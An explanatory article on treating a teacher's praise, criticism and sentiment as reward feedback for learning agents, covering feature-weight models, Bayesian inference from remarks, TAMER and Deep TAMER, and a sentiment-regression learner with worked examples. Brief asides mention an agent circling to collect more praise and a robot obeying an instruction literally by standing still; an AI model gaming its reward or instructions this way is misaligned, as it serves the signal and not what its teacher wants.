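# Interpreting praise, criticism and sentiment in utterances as reward feedback

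## Remarks, rewards and features

Learning from evaluative remarks is a form of machine learning in which a person, the teacher, watches an artificial agent, the learner, and comments on what it does, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. The agent may be a robot, a game character or a chatbot. An evaluative remark is a spoken or written judgement of what the agent did, such as "good job", "not a good move" or "no, not like that". The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as possible.

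People have wanted to teach machines by talking to them for about as long as the field of AI has existed. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed teaching a machine English and then instructing it much as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy, whose 1959 "Advice Taker" was a design for a program that would learn from what people told it. Part of the appeal is that judging a task is easier than doing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares a teacher who only watches and judges to a sports coach, who can help athletes despite usually being unable to perform at their level.

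Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, but a remark consists of words. Someone has to decide what number "not like that" stands for and what that number applies to. Most research on this problem uses the same simple model of what a teacher wants, which an example can illustrate.

### The cup, the vase and the rug

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of tea from the kitchen counter to a table in the next room. A rug covers much of the floor in between, and a glass vase stands close to the straight path to the table. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position, how full the cup is, where the vase stands) and takes some action, such as stepping forward or left. The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from counter to table produces a trajectory, the sequence of the robot's states and actions.

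The teacher cares about some properties of those steps and is indifferent to others. A feature is a describable property of a state or action that may matter to her, such as "passes close to the vase"; in the simplest case its value is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. A feature weight is the amount of reward, positive or negative, that she attaches to the feature. The reward for taking action a in state s is then

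R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

where φ(s,a) is the list of feature values for that step, w is the list of weights, and the dot means: multiply each value by its weight and add up the results. For a whole trajectory there is no need to go step by step. It is enough to count how often each feature occurred (the feature counts) and multiply the counts by the weights.

Say the robot first takes the straight route, turns sharply to miss the vase and slops some tea. A run that starts to the left is longer but stays clear of the vase and needs no sharp turn. With weights invented for the purpose, the sums look like this:

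| Feature | Teacher's weight | Count, straight route | Count, left-hand route |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes close to the vase | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| steps on the rug | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| spills on the rug | −6 | 1 | 0 |
| delivers the cup | +10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total reward** | | **−4** | **+10** |

This teacher minds tea on her rug, but not the robot walking on it. A learner that knew her weights could compare the two routes and choose the left-hand one without any remarks.

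Adding features up in this way is a strong simplification. It makes two passes by the vase exactly twice as bad as one, and it cannot express a rule like "the rug is fine unless the cup is full" without a separate feature for "on the rug with a full cup". Researchers accept these limits because a learner can estimate a short list of weights from little data. Recent work still uses this form. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a semi-autonomous car that a driver corrects by hand and by voice, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies it to a robot that has to find out which features its teacher left unclear. The features may come from an engineer, from training data or, more recently, from a language model that reads a description of the task.

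### A remark as evidence about the weights

The learner listens to the teacher because she knows w and it does not. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug down from a cabinet. The robot cannot directly observe how much the person cares about keeping the mug upright or close to the table, and these weights differ between people and can change from task to task or even from day to day. In the study, the person pushed the arm, and each push was evidence about the weights. A remark such as "good job" can likewise be treated as evidence about w.

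Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Write u for the remark and τ for the trajectory it followed. Then

P(w | u, τ) ∝ P(u | w, τ) · P(w)

The plausibility of a set of weights after the remark depends on its plausibility before the remark, multiplied by the probability that a teacher with those weights would make that remark about that run.

Suppose the robot takes the straight run and the teacher says "not a good move". The learner starts with four equally likely guesses about her: she dislikes the robot going near the vase, she dislikes tea on the rug, she dislikes the robot being on the rug at all, or she dislikes none of these. Suppose also that a teacher with any one of the three dislikes would complain about this run 80 per cent of the time, and a teacher with none would complain 10 per cent of the time. After the remark, each dislike has a probability of 32 per cent, and the probability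 of "none of these" has fallen from 25 to 4 per cent. The learner now has good reason to think something was wrong, but it can't tell whether the problem was the vase, the tea or the rug, because all three features occurred in the run.

The answer also depends on the 80 and the 10, which are assumptions about how this teacher talks. If she complains about half the runs she has nothing against, "none of these" still has a probability of 17 per cent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to get such numbers. It treats everything a person does in response to a robot as a choice among options. Each option stands for one or more trajectories, and the probability of choosing it rises exponentially with their reward. One parameter sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and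 even switching the robot off all fit the scheme, so a learner can combine them in one calculation. It is easy to specify the trajectories that "avoid the rug" stands for (all those that stay off it), but much harder to do so for "great".

### Three kinds of remark

Teachers do more than say whether someone did well or badly. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth, and the teacher then sent the learner feedback by chat. Teachers received no instructions about what kind of feedback to write. Drawing on research into classroom feedback, the researchers sorted the messages into three kinds by target, meaning the actions or features a message is about.

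The target of an evaluation ("good job") is what the learner just did. The target of an instruction given after the fact ("you should have gone left") is the actions the learner could have taken but did not. A description ("I don't like the rug getting wet") is about a feature directly, whatever the learner did. With the features in the order of the table, an evaluation of the straight run concerns the counts (2, 3, 1, 1), the instruction concerns the counts of the left-hand route, (0, 5, 0, 1), and the description concerns a single feature, (0, 0, 1, 0).

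The four earlier guesses can also be checked against the other two kinds of remark. "You should have gone left" is evidence against the guess that the teacher dislikes the robot being on the rug at all, since the left-hand route has five steps on the rug and the straight one has three. It still leaves the vase and tea guesses equally likely. "I don't like the rug getting wet" alone settles the question of the tea, but gives no information about the vase.

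In the game, 63 per cent of the episodes contained evaluations, 34 per cent descriptions and only 6 per cent instructions. These shares come from an imperfect automatic classifier, which scored 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Instructions were probably rare largely because of the game, as Sumers and colleagues suggest, since spelling out the best set of shapes to collect is laborious, whereas a householder can easily say "go left". Teachers mostly began with descriptions and moved to evaluations, the least specific kind of remark, as the learner's score improved, but the trend reversed when learners did badly on the sixth level.

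A newer study arrived at a similar division without starting from it. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots learning and asked after each clip how they would help the robot learn. The 204 answers fell into five groups: evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstration, sharing information about the task, and deliberately holding back. The first two correspond well to evaluations and after-the-fact instructions. Information sharing is a looser match for descriptions, because it included things like giving the robot a map. The participants wrote about what they would do and never spoke to a robot, and one researcher did the main sorting, so the study is better evidence for the split between kinds of remark than for how common each kind is.

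The kinds of remark also differ in how well they apply to new situations. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, simulated a speaker who knows which mushrooms are good to eat and a listener who has to pick them. The speaker could either name a mushroom to pick or state the worth of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2. When the listener had a single choice to make, naming the mushroom earned the highest average reward possible. When the listener had to go on choosing alone, from patches the speaker had not seen, descriptions did better, and a speaker free to use both ended up using only descriptions. Similarly, in the household example, "go left" is good advice for this room, while the remark about wet rugs applies in the bedroom too. However, the simulated listener treated an instruction only as the name of an action. A learner that infers why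 left was better, as in the calculation above, learns more from the instruction.

A description can also mention something missing from the learner's list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which the list can be wrong: it may lack a feature that matters, include one that does not, or define one at the wrong level of generality, as when a robot keeps coffee away from laptops but not phones. The researchers had a language model add, broaden or remove features after each spoken correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In their small simulated rooms, an older method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening. They used remarks only to identify which features matter, and learned the weights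 from demonstrations. This is a more modest use of language than treating praise as evidence about w, and it avoids having to assign a number to a speaker's tone.

Evaluations can convey little about what to do instead. *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (2018) argues that "Bad dog!" leaves a robot to search a huge space of alternatives, when the user usually knows exactly what it did wrong. Similarly, *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that users' complaints to chatbots often signal dissatisfaction but offer little guidance on what to do next.

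Najar and Chetouani separate evaluative feedback, which judges an action, from corrective feedback, which implies that the action was wrong and also supplies the right one. "No, not like that" falls between the two because it judges the action and only begins to correct it. "Like that" suggests the teacher still wants her tea but objects to how the learner went about it, though she doesn't say what she would have preferred. The learner should treat the remark as a negative evaluation of the run, with a hint that another way of doing the same job would please her, and watch for the next thing she says, which will often be the correction.

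Mixed remarks are hard to label. *FLUID* (2026), which annotates conversations in which an instructor guides someone through a task, labels what a turn does separately from what it is about, much as we separate kind from target. But each turn gets only one label for what it does, and a correction that also expresses approval is labeled as a correction. That is reasonable for studying instructors, though a learner trained on these labels would miss the praise in "lovely, but keep off the rug".

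### Four questions about any remark

To turn a remark into evidence about w, the designer of a learner has to decide whether the remark is an evaluation, how positive it is, what it is about, and what the speaker meant by it.

It can be hard to tell whether an utterance is an evaluation. In "great, now bring the sugar", the word "great" may only mark the move to the next request. Many of the teachers in the shape-collecting game typed only "top left" or "pink circles", with no evaluative word. The problem hardly arises with button feedback, as in the TAMER system, where the teacher sends one of a small fixed set of signals by key press while the agent acts. Every press is an evaluation, and the key determines whether it is positive or negative.

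Sumers and colleagues used off-the-shelf software to give each remark a sentiment score, a number for how positive it is, and then used the scores in a regression to estimate the weights. On their scale, "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" scored −10. Because the software rates only the wording, a remark gets the same score whether the teacher praises everything or rarely gives praise.

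A system must also work out what a remark refers to. Abi Nader and colleagues contrast a driver who says "Stay away!" with both a puddle and a traffic cone beside the car and one who says "Stay away from cones". Their system uses a language model to label which features a remark concerns, which direction the weights should move and how confident the reading is. The vague remark therefore produces a cautious change spread over two features, while the specific one produces a large change to one. Credit assignment is deciding how much of the praise or blame each action or feature receives. For "not a good move" after the tea run, that means dividing −10 among the vase, the spill, the rug and the delivery, even though the delivery succeeded.

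The last question concerns the gap between a teacher's words and her intention. A literal reading uses only the words and their sentiment, so a robot told to "keep the rug dry" can obey by never leaving the kitchen. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot satisfies by standing still, although a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A pragmatic reading also asks why the teacher chose those words over others, or over saying nothing. This requires an assumption about what else she might have said. Nobody observes the remarks she decided against, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer can guess them wrongly, in which case the learner will infer the wrong reward.

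## Button feedback and how remarks differ from it

Having the teacher press one of two keys instead of speaking avoids most of these difficulties, but the learner still has to work out which action she meant. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) designed a learner around that problem, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It is simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it a useful baseline for judging what a remark adds.

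### How TAMER works

The teacher watches the learner and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER treats the presses as samples of a function H(s,a), the approval this teacher would give to action a in state s, and estimates it as Ĥ(s,a). In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted sum of features, v·φ(s,a). This has the same form as the reward formula in the tea example, but v predicts key presses, whereas w described what the teacher wants.

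At every time step the learner does the following:

1. It checks whether the teacher has pressed a key since the last step. If she hasn't, the model stays as it is, because she may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped training.
2. If she has, a credit rule spreads the signal h (say +1 or −1) over the learner's recent actions, according to how long people take to react.
3. A regression compares h with the signal the model predicted for those actions, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error.
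4. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted signal in the current state.

The choice of action ignores everything that happens afterwards. An ordinary reinforcement learner would add up the reward it expects over the whole future, but Knox and Stone saw no need for this, on the grounds that the teacher has already thought ahead. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a move in checkers that loses no pieces at the time but leads to a bad position. A good teacher marks it down at once, so the learner does not have to trace the eventual defeat back to it. All Ĥ has to do is rank the actions as she would. (A learner that does add up praise over time can end up going round in circles to collect more of it.)

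The short horizon makes more work for the teacher. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), who also used TAMER to teach a real robot to follow or avoid its trainer, concede in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the teacher has to micromanage. A TAMER robot that gets approval for putting the cup on the table does not learn from this to leave the kitchen, so the teacher has to approve each leg of the journey.

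### One key press over three time steps

The credit rule needs an estimate of how late a press comes. Knox and colleagues took theirs from an experiment by William Hockley, in which people searched a display and pressed a button to give their answer. The response times rise quickly to a peak and trail off slowly, and a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28 has roughly that shape. Knox and Stone also gave no credit to anything less than 0.2 seconds old, because nobody reacts that fast. If the curve starts at that point, the density is

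f(x) = ((x − 0.2) / 0.28²) · e^(−(x − 0.2)/0.28) for x > 0.2

where x is the number of seconds between the action and the press. The most likely delay is about half a second. The credit for a time step is the area under the curve between the step's end and its start, which is the probability that this step was the one the teacher meant. Knox and Stone assume that each press has a single action as its target, and they admit that this will sometimes be wrong.

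Suppose the tea robot acts every half second. It walks along the rug, passes the vase, and has just stepped onto bare floor when the teacher presses the minus key.

| Seconds before the press | What the robot did | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.0 | walked on the rug | 0.17 |
| 1.0 to 0.5 | walked on the rug, close to the vase | 0.49 |
| 0.5 to 0 | stepped onto bare floor | 0.29 |

The remaining 0.05 belongs to earlier steps, which we can leave aside. Adding up the credit for each feature gives 0.66 for the rug and 0.49 for the vase. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts 0 and receives −1, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the rug's weight becomes −0.066 and the vase's becomes −0.049. The model now scores the rug as worse than the vase, although this teacher doesn't mind a robot on her rug.

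Later presses can repair the mistake. Suppose the robot crosses the rug again, well away from the vase, and the teacher presses the plus key. All the credit goes to steps on the rug. The model predicted −0.066 and got +1, so the rug's weight rises by 0.107 to +0.041, while the vase's weight stays at −0.049. The weights are still off, since her true weight for the rug is zero, but the learner now prefers a route over the rug to one beside the vase. A learner that gets many presses in varied situations can do without the teacher's explanations.

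### Tetris, Mountain Car and Bowling

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two computer games. The learner did not use the game score, but the teachers knew what counted toward it and were told to train the learner to score well. For each game, at least a quarter of the teachers could not program.

In Tetris, the learner decided where to drop each falling piece. It made less than one decision a second, so a teacher could judge each one and TAMER did not have to spread credit for the feedback across several decisions. Nine people trained learners. After two practice runs, their learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Of the earlier methods that Knox and Stone list for comparison, the one that improved fastest at the start had cleared 5 lines by the third game and needed 120 games to reach its peak of 50. Methods that learned without a teacher eventually cleared far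 more lines. One reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, though it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the TAMER teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the learner any further.

In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Here TAMER did spread the credit, but evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so neither game used the gamma curve. Knox and Stone compared learners trained by nineteen people with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for its results after 3 attempts and the other for its results after 20. The TAMER learners beat the 3-attempt version on average throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version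 for the first five attempts and then did about as well. Learners with the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

These results are old, but they show that agents trained with TAMER improved quickly at first and then levelled off at modest performance. The quick early improvement makes TAMER attractive when each attempt takes a lot of time or resources.

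*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to the Atari game Bowling, where the learner sees only the screen. Two successive images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a hand-made list of features, so *Deep TAMER* replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. It trained the first part of the network in advance, without a teacher, to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers. Only the small remaining part had to learn from key presses.

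Deep TAMER also reuses presses. It stores each one with the actions it might refer to and makes another update from this store every 10 time steps, while the teachers gave a signal about once every 25. The regression is different too. In the example above, TAMER would adjust its weights until the blend of its three predictions, 0.17 of the first plus 0.49 of the second plus 0.29 of the third, came close to −1. Deep TAMER moves each prediction towards −1 separately, the middle one most strongly. Warnell and colleagues think this better reflects how people intend their feedback, as a verdict on individual actions.

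After a 10-minute practice session, nine people each trained a learner for 15 minutes. The average learner overtook the teachers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15, and six of the nine learners ended up better than their teachers. The original TAMER, which uses a weighted sum, learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same 15 minutes.

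A small side experiment by Warnell and colleagues matters more for remarks. They spread the credit from each press evenly over actions from about 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier and compared this with the gamma curve, with nine teachers for one and eight for the other. The even spread worked better. The teachers had tended to wait until the pins fell, so their presses came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw that mattered. The gamma curve puts only about 1 per cent of the credit on actions more than 2 seconds old, while the even spread puts more than half there. The right delay depends on when the teacher can see the result of an action as well as on how quickly she can press the button.

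### Timing and frequency

Remarks make the timing of feedback less certain. A button press happens at one instant, but "not a good move" takes about a second to say, and a Mountain Car learner would act six or seven times in that second. A designer has to decide whether to measure the delay from the first word or the last. Written remarks are slower still. In Sumers and colleagues' shape-collecting game, teachers could take as long as they liked to write after each attempt.

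People may also give feedback earlier when they speak than when they press a button. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, by Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, people talked freely to a robotic dinosaur that was choosing toy buildings to knock down, and they did not wait for it to finish an action before commenting. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), people who gave a robotic system numerical feedback waited until it had settled. The robots and tasks were different, so the difference in timing may not come from speaking versus pressing. People can also click early. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people could click on an object in a virtual kitchen to reward the learner for doing something with it. When the learner faced an empty bowl or tray, 15 of 18 people rewarded it for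 objects it had never touched, apparently to encourage what they thought it was about to do. TAMER's credit rule assumes that all feedback is about the past, so it would wrongly credit this encouragement to earlier actions. A remark such as "yes, pick up the bowl" at least gives a clue that the speaker means an action still to come.

Button presses are much more frequent than remarks. A 15-minute Bowling session produced about 1,000 signals, while Sumers and colleagues collected 1,040 messages in their whole experiment. Their game exaggerates the gap because it allowed feedback only between attempts, but people will still give fewer signals when they have to find words than when they only have to press a key.

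Feedback also becomes less frequent over time. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the amount of feedback rose early in training and then fell steeply in all four experimental conditions. Teachers who talk can instead change what they say, as those in the shape-collecting game did when they shifted from descriptions to evaluations. When a teacher with two keys loses interest or is satisfied, the learner gets no feedback, and interpreting her silence is a separate problem.

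### Grades, targets and advice

Feedback given with two keys can be positive or negative, but its strength can't vary. Remarks seem much more finely graded. On the sentiment scale that Sumers and colleagues used, "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, while "Not a good move" scored −10. It's unclear how much of that difference reflects what the teachers felt, since one may simply have used a harsher word. Tone of voice also conveys some of the grading. Kim and colleagues found that people spoke to the dinosaur with intense emotion without being asked to, and a transcript would not capture the emotion in their voices.

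Whether graded feedback is useful depends on the learner. TAMER only has to rank actions, so two keys are enough if the teacher uses them consistently. Averaging repeated presses also produces some grading. If the teacher presses minus eight times out of ten for an action and plus the other two times, the average signal is −0.6. A learner that estimates the weights in w needs magnitudes, because it has to work out whether avoiding a spill is worth a long detour. A word like "terrible" conveys a magnitude that would otherwise take many presses.

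The biggest difference between a remark and a button press is that a remark can specify its target. The timing of a press is the only clue to its target, unless the designer provides another, such as the clickable bowls and trays. "I don't like the rug getting wet" names its target, so it can arrive ten seconds late without doing any harm. Most remarks are less helpful. Evaluations such as "good job" were the most common kind in the shape-collecting game, and "good job" spreads credit over all eight seconds of an attempt, compared with about a second and a half of behaviour for a press. Bare praise after a long attempt is therefore the weakest kind of feedback, because it has neither the precise timing of a press nor the named target of a description.

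Remarks can also include advice. Buttons can convey advice too if the designer provides a key for each action, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several studies in which people used buttons or similar controls to suggest actions. But the designer has to anticipate the advice, and is unlikely to have provided a key for something like "keep the rug dry".

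Knox and Stone knew that advice holds more information than a verdict, but gave two reasons for not using it. Computers could not understand ordinary language, so advisers had to write in a programming or scripting language. Teachers also often know that something went well or badly without knowing why, which makes advice harder to give than a verdict. The first reason has largely gone, because language models can now turn a driver's comment into labelled features, as the car system described earlier does. The second still holds. The people who trained better bowlers than themselves could recognise a good throw, but many probably could not have explained how to make one.

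### What interpretation costs

A button press can be wrong because the teacher hit the wrong key, misjudged the action or reacted late. Teachers can also misjudge the action or react late when they make a remark, and the software may then misread the remark. Speech recognition can get the words wrong, a classifier can mistake an instruction for an evaluation, the sentiment score can have the wrong sign, and the learner can attach the remark to the wrong feature.

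Policy Shaping, a method that treats feedback as evidence about which actions are right, offers a way to see what a wrong sign costs. Zhang and colleagues give its formula. Let C be the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and Δ the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals an action has received. The probability that the action is a good one is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

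If a teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and gives feedback by key press, the learner can be 94 per cent sure after two approvals that an action is correct. If she speaks instead, and the software correctly classifies her remarks as positive or negative 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the learner receives the correct judgement falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. Two approvals then leave the learner 89 per cent sure, and a third raises this to 96 per cent.

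So one extra remark more than makes up for this error rate. An extra remark is easy to get when remarks are plentiful, but they usually aren't. Sign errors are also easier to correct than errors about what a remark refers to. If the software consistently attributes complaints about the vase to the rug, more remarks will only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

It isn't always obvious which channel a system is using. Knox and Stone say that a teacher could shape a TAMER agent by saying "yes" and "no", which works like pressing keys. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), teachers could say only those two words to help a robot bring an acorn to a squirrel. With so few words, the software has little to misinterpret, and teachers have to convey anything else through tone.

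### Experiments that compare channels

Few studies directly compare button feedback with remarks. None of the studies here ran the ideal experiment, in which the same people would train the same learner on the same task, once with keys and once by talking freely.

The closest experiment compared spoken critique with spoken advice. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), 24 people who were not experts in machine learning each trained two agents to find an injured person in a radiation leak and bring him to the exit. One agent used Policy Shaping and learned from free-form critique such as "Good job" or "You're wasting time", which sentiment software sorted into positive and negative. The other learned from four words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". Once told "right", it kept moving right for several steps before choosing its own actions again, and it moved right again whenever it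 returned to the same place. Half the people started with one agent and half with the other.

Afterwards they rated each agent from 0 to 10 on frustration, performance, intelligence, how clearly it used what they said and how quickly it responded. The agent that took advice did significantly better on all five. It also took less time to train, needed fewer steps to finish the task and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input. Krening and Feigh later published the study as a conference paper, *Newtonian Action Advice* (2019), with the same conclusions.

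Krening also ran simulations in which a program played the teacher. To keep the input equal, the program turned its advice into critique by approving actions that matched the advice and disapproving all others. The critique agent received feedback on 98 per cent of time steps but learned more slowly than an advice agent that received it on 20 per cent. This is partly because the advice "right" tells the agent which of four directions to take, while the critique "no" leaves three possibilities.

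Advice also let the teacher choose the agent's route. In the simulation, two words sent the agent along the shortest path, right beside the radiation, for a reward of 102. Four words sent it along a safer route for a reward of 100. A learner guided only by the score would end up taking the path beside the radiation, even if the teacher preferred the safer one.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of advice, though. The advice agent had to recognise only four words, while the critique agent depended on sentiment software trained on film reviews. The advice agent also repeated each instruction for several steps, and the critique agent had no equivalent feature. Some of the frustration may have come from the sentiment software rather than from critique itself. Both advice and critique were spoken, so the study didn't test key presses. A key press would have reached the learner with the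 right sign every time, which might have narrowed the gap.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, some trainers using the TAMER framework were instructed to give feedback through their facial expressions as well as key presses. They pressed keys about as often as trainers who used keys alone, both in ordinary training and in a version with a competition between trainers. This suggests that asking for a second signal need not reduce use of the first, though the result may not carry over to talking, because a sentence takes more effort than a smile. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* also lists a study by Hsiung and colleagues that let people choose between evaluating and advising a robot.

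### Choosing a channel

Keys are a better choice than remarks when the learner acts quickly and someone can watch it for a quarter of an hour and judge its behaviour but not explain it. They also suit a task that nobody has broken down into features, because pressing a key requires no vocabulary. Bowling met all of these conditions.

Remarks are better than key presses when attempts are few or expensive, when several things went wrong at once, or when the teacher knows exactly what she objects to. If a robot has spilled tea on her rug, for example, she will not want to watch ten more spills so that it can learn from the minus key. Remarks are also the obvious choice when her hands are full or the lesson has to apply in rooms the robot hasn't seen. They work best if she says what she liked or disliked. If people will mostly say "good job" at the end of a long run, the system's designer would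 do better to provide a key and ask them to press it as they watch.

If both button presses and remarks are available, it makes sense to take the timing from the press and the reason from the remark. If someone presses minus as the robot passes the vase and says "too close to the glass" a few seconds later, the learner would get more information than from either signal alone, and the software could check its interpretation of the words against the press.

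## A complete method: regressing sentiment on features

Sumers and colleagues built a learner that estimates a teacher's feature weights from whatever she types. Most earlier systems accepted one kind of input, such as key presses, commands or demonstrations. This one accepts evaluations, instructions and descriptions, and uses the same regression on all of them to find the weights that best explain the sentiment of her remarks. They published it in 2021, before language models were in general use, and each step is simple enough to check by hand.

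### The game and its teachers

The learner plays the shape-collecting game described earlier. Each level has 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen, and lasts eight seconds, which is enough time to reach only one corner. Each object is worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner sees only its colour and shape. Colour stands for the sign of the value and shape for its size, so for one teacher pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Shuffling the colours and shapes gives 36 codes, and the learner doesn't know in advance which one its teacher has.

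Three colours and three shapes make nine kinds of object. Each kind is a feature whose weight the learner has to estimate. A trajectory in this game is the set of objects collected, or the haul. A corner with five objects has 31 possible hauls, so the four corners of a level have 124. The learner adds up the weights for each haul and picks the haul with the highest total. What it collects on one level doesn't affect the next, so it doesn't need to plan ahead.

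The 104 pairs of people in the original experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and each pair played ten levels. Teacher and learner received the same bonus, based on the learner's score, so the teacher had a reason to be helpful. Their messages form the study's corpus, in which an episode is one level and the feedback on it. Evaluations appeared in 63 per cent of episodes, descriptions in 34 per cent and instructions in 6 per cent. These add up to more than 100 because a teacher could write several things at once. Some learners ignored their teachers, which frustrated the teachers, and some teachers misunderstood the task or wrote about something else. The researchers kept these pairs because they considered such problems part of real teaching.

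### From a message to a score and a target

The learner processes a message in four steps:

1. It splits the message at exclamation marks, full stops, commas and semicolons, and handles each piece separately.
2. A classifier decides whether the piece is an evaluation, an instruction or a description. The researchers labelled 685 utterances from pilot games and trained a logistic regression on them, a simple statistical model that here looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The 0.86 mentioned earlier is its weighted F1 score, which counts both wrong labels and missed cases.
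3. VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of social media posts, gives the piece a number between −1 and 1. The learner multiplies this by 30 to get the sentiment score, written ζ (zeta).
4. The kind of remark determines the target, a list f with one entry per feature.

The researchers' own examples show the result:

| Remark | Kind | Features in the target f | Score ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | evaluation | everything the learner just collected | +17 |
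| "Not a good move" | evaluation | everything the learner just collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | instruction | everything in the top-left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | description | blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | description | yellow objects | −16 |

Finally, the learner scales f so that its entries add up to 1. This gives each remark the same total weight whatever its kind, so praise has the same effect after one pink square as after five.

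Splitting utterances at commas helps with mixed remarks. It separates the praise in "Lovely, but keep off the rug" from the part about the rug. But it also splits "no, not like that" into two complaints, and the learner counts both.

The rule for instructions is the crudest of the three. It searches the text for the name of a corner and puts all five objects there into f, including any that the teacher would have left alone. If the top-left corner holds two pink squares worth 9 points each and three yellow triangles worth −2 each, the triangles get three-fifths of the target, so "Top left would have been better" raises their estimated worth more than the squares'.

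Any such rule is also a guess about how teachers think. For evaluations, Sumers and colleagues assume that a teacher judges the objects the learner picked up, so their learner ignores the objects it left behind. They mention an alternative, in which she judges the preferences that the learner's choice seems to reveal. The objects left behind would then matter too, and "good job" after a learner skips four yellow squares would be evidence about yellow squares.

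### One remark worked through

The learner treats the sentiment score as a noisy measurement of the reward in the target:

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

The score comes from a bell curve centred on f·w, the average worth of the objects that the remark is about. The variance σ², which the researchers set to 1/2, measures how widely scores spread around that average. Before any remark, the learner's belief about each weight is also a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 25. Its standard deviation is 5, so about 95 per cent of the curve lies between −10 and 10, the range of values that players saw in practice.

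With these assumptions Bayes' rule has an exact solution, and the belief after a remark is again a bell curve. For the first remark, the new mean and variance of the weight of feature j are

mean = 25 · f_j · ζ / (25 · S + 1/2)

variance = 25 − (25 · f_j)² / (25 · S + 1/2)

where S is the sum of the squares of the entries of f.

Suppose the learner collects two pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores 17. The target is 2/3 for pink squares, 1/3 for blue circles and 0 for the other seven features, so S is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 and the denominator is 14.4. The new mean for pink squares is 25 × 2/3 × 17 / 14.4, or about 19.7, and for blue circles it is about 9.8.

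| Feature | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink square | 0 | 19.7 | 5 | 2.4 |
| blue circle | 0 | 9.8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| each of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learner now rates pink squares twice as highly as blue circles only because it collected twice as many. The teacher may have praised the haul in spite of the circle. If pink squares are worth 9 points each and blue circles −5, the haul is worth 13 points and deserves praise, but the learner has given blue circles a positive rating.

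The calculation keeps track of this doubt. The learner puts the average worth of the haul at 16.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, but it is much less sure how that worth divides between squares and circles. Its errors about the two are negatively correlated (−0.9), so if a later remark about pink squares alone lowers the estimate for them, it will raise the one for blue circles. A description leaves much less doubt. If the first remark had been "The light-blue squares are high valued", the weight for blue squares would have gone to 12.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the other eight weights would not have moved.

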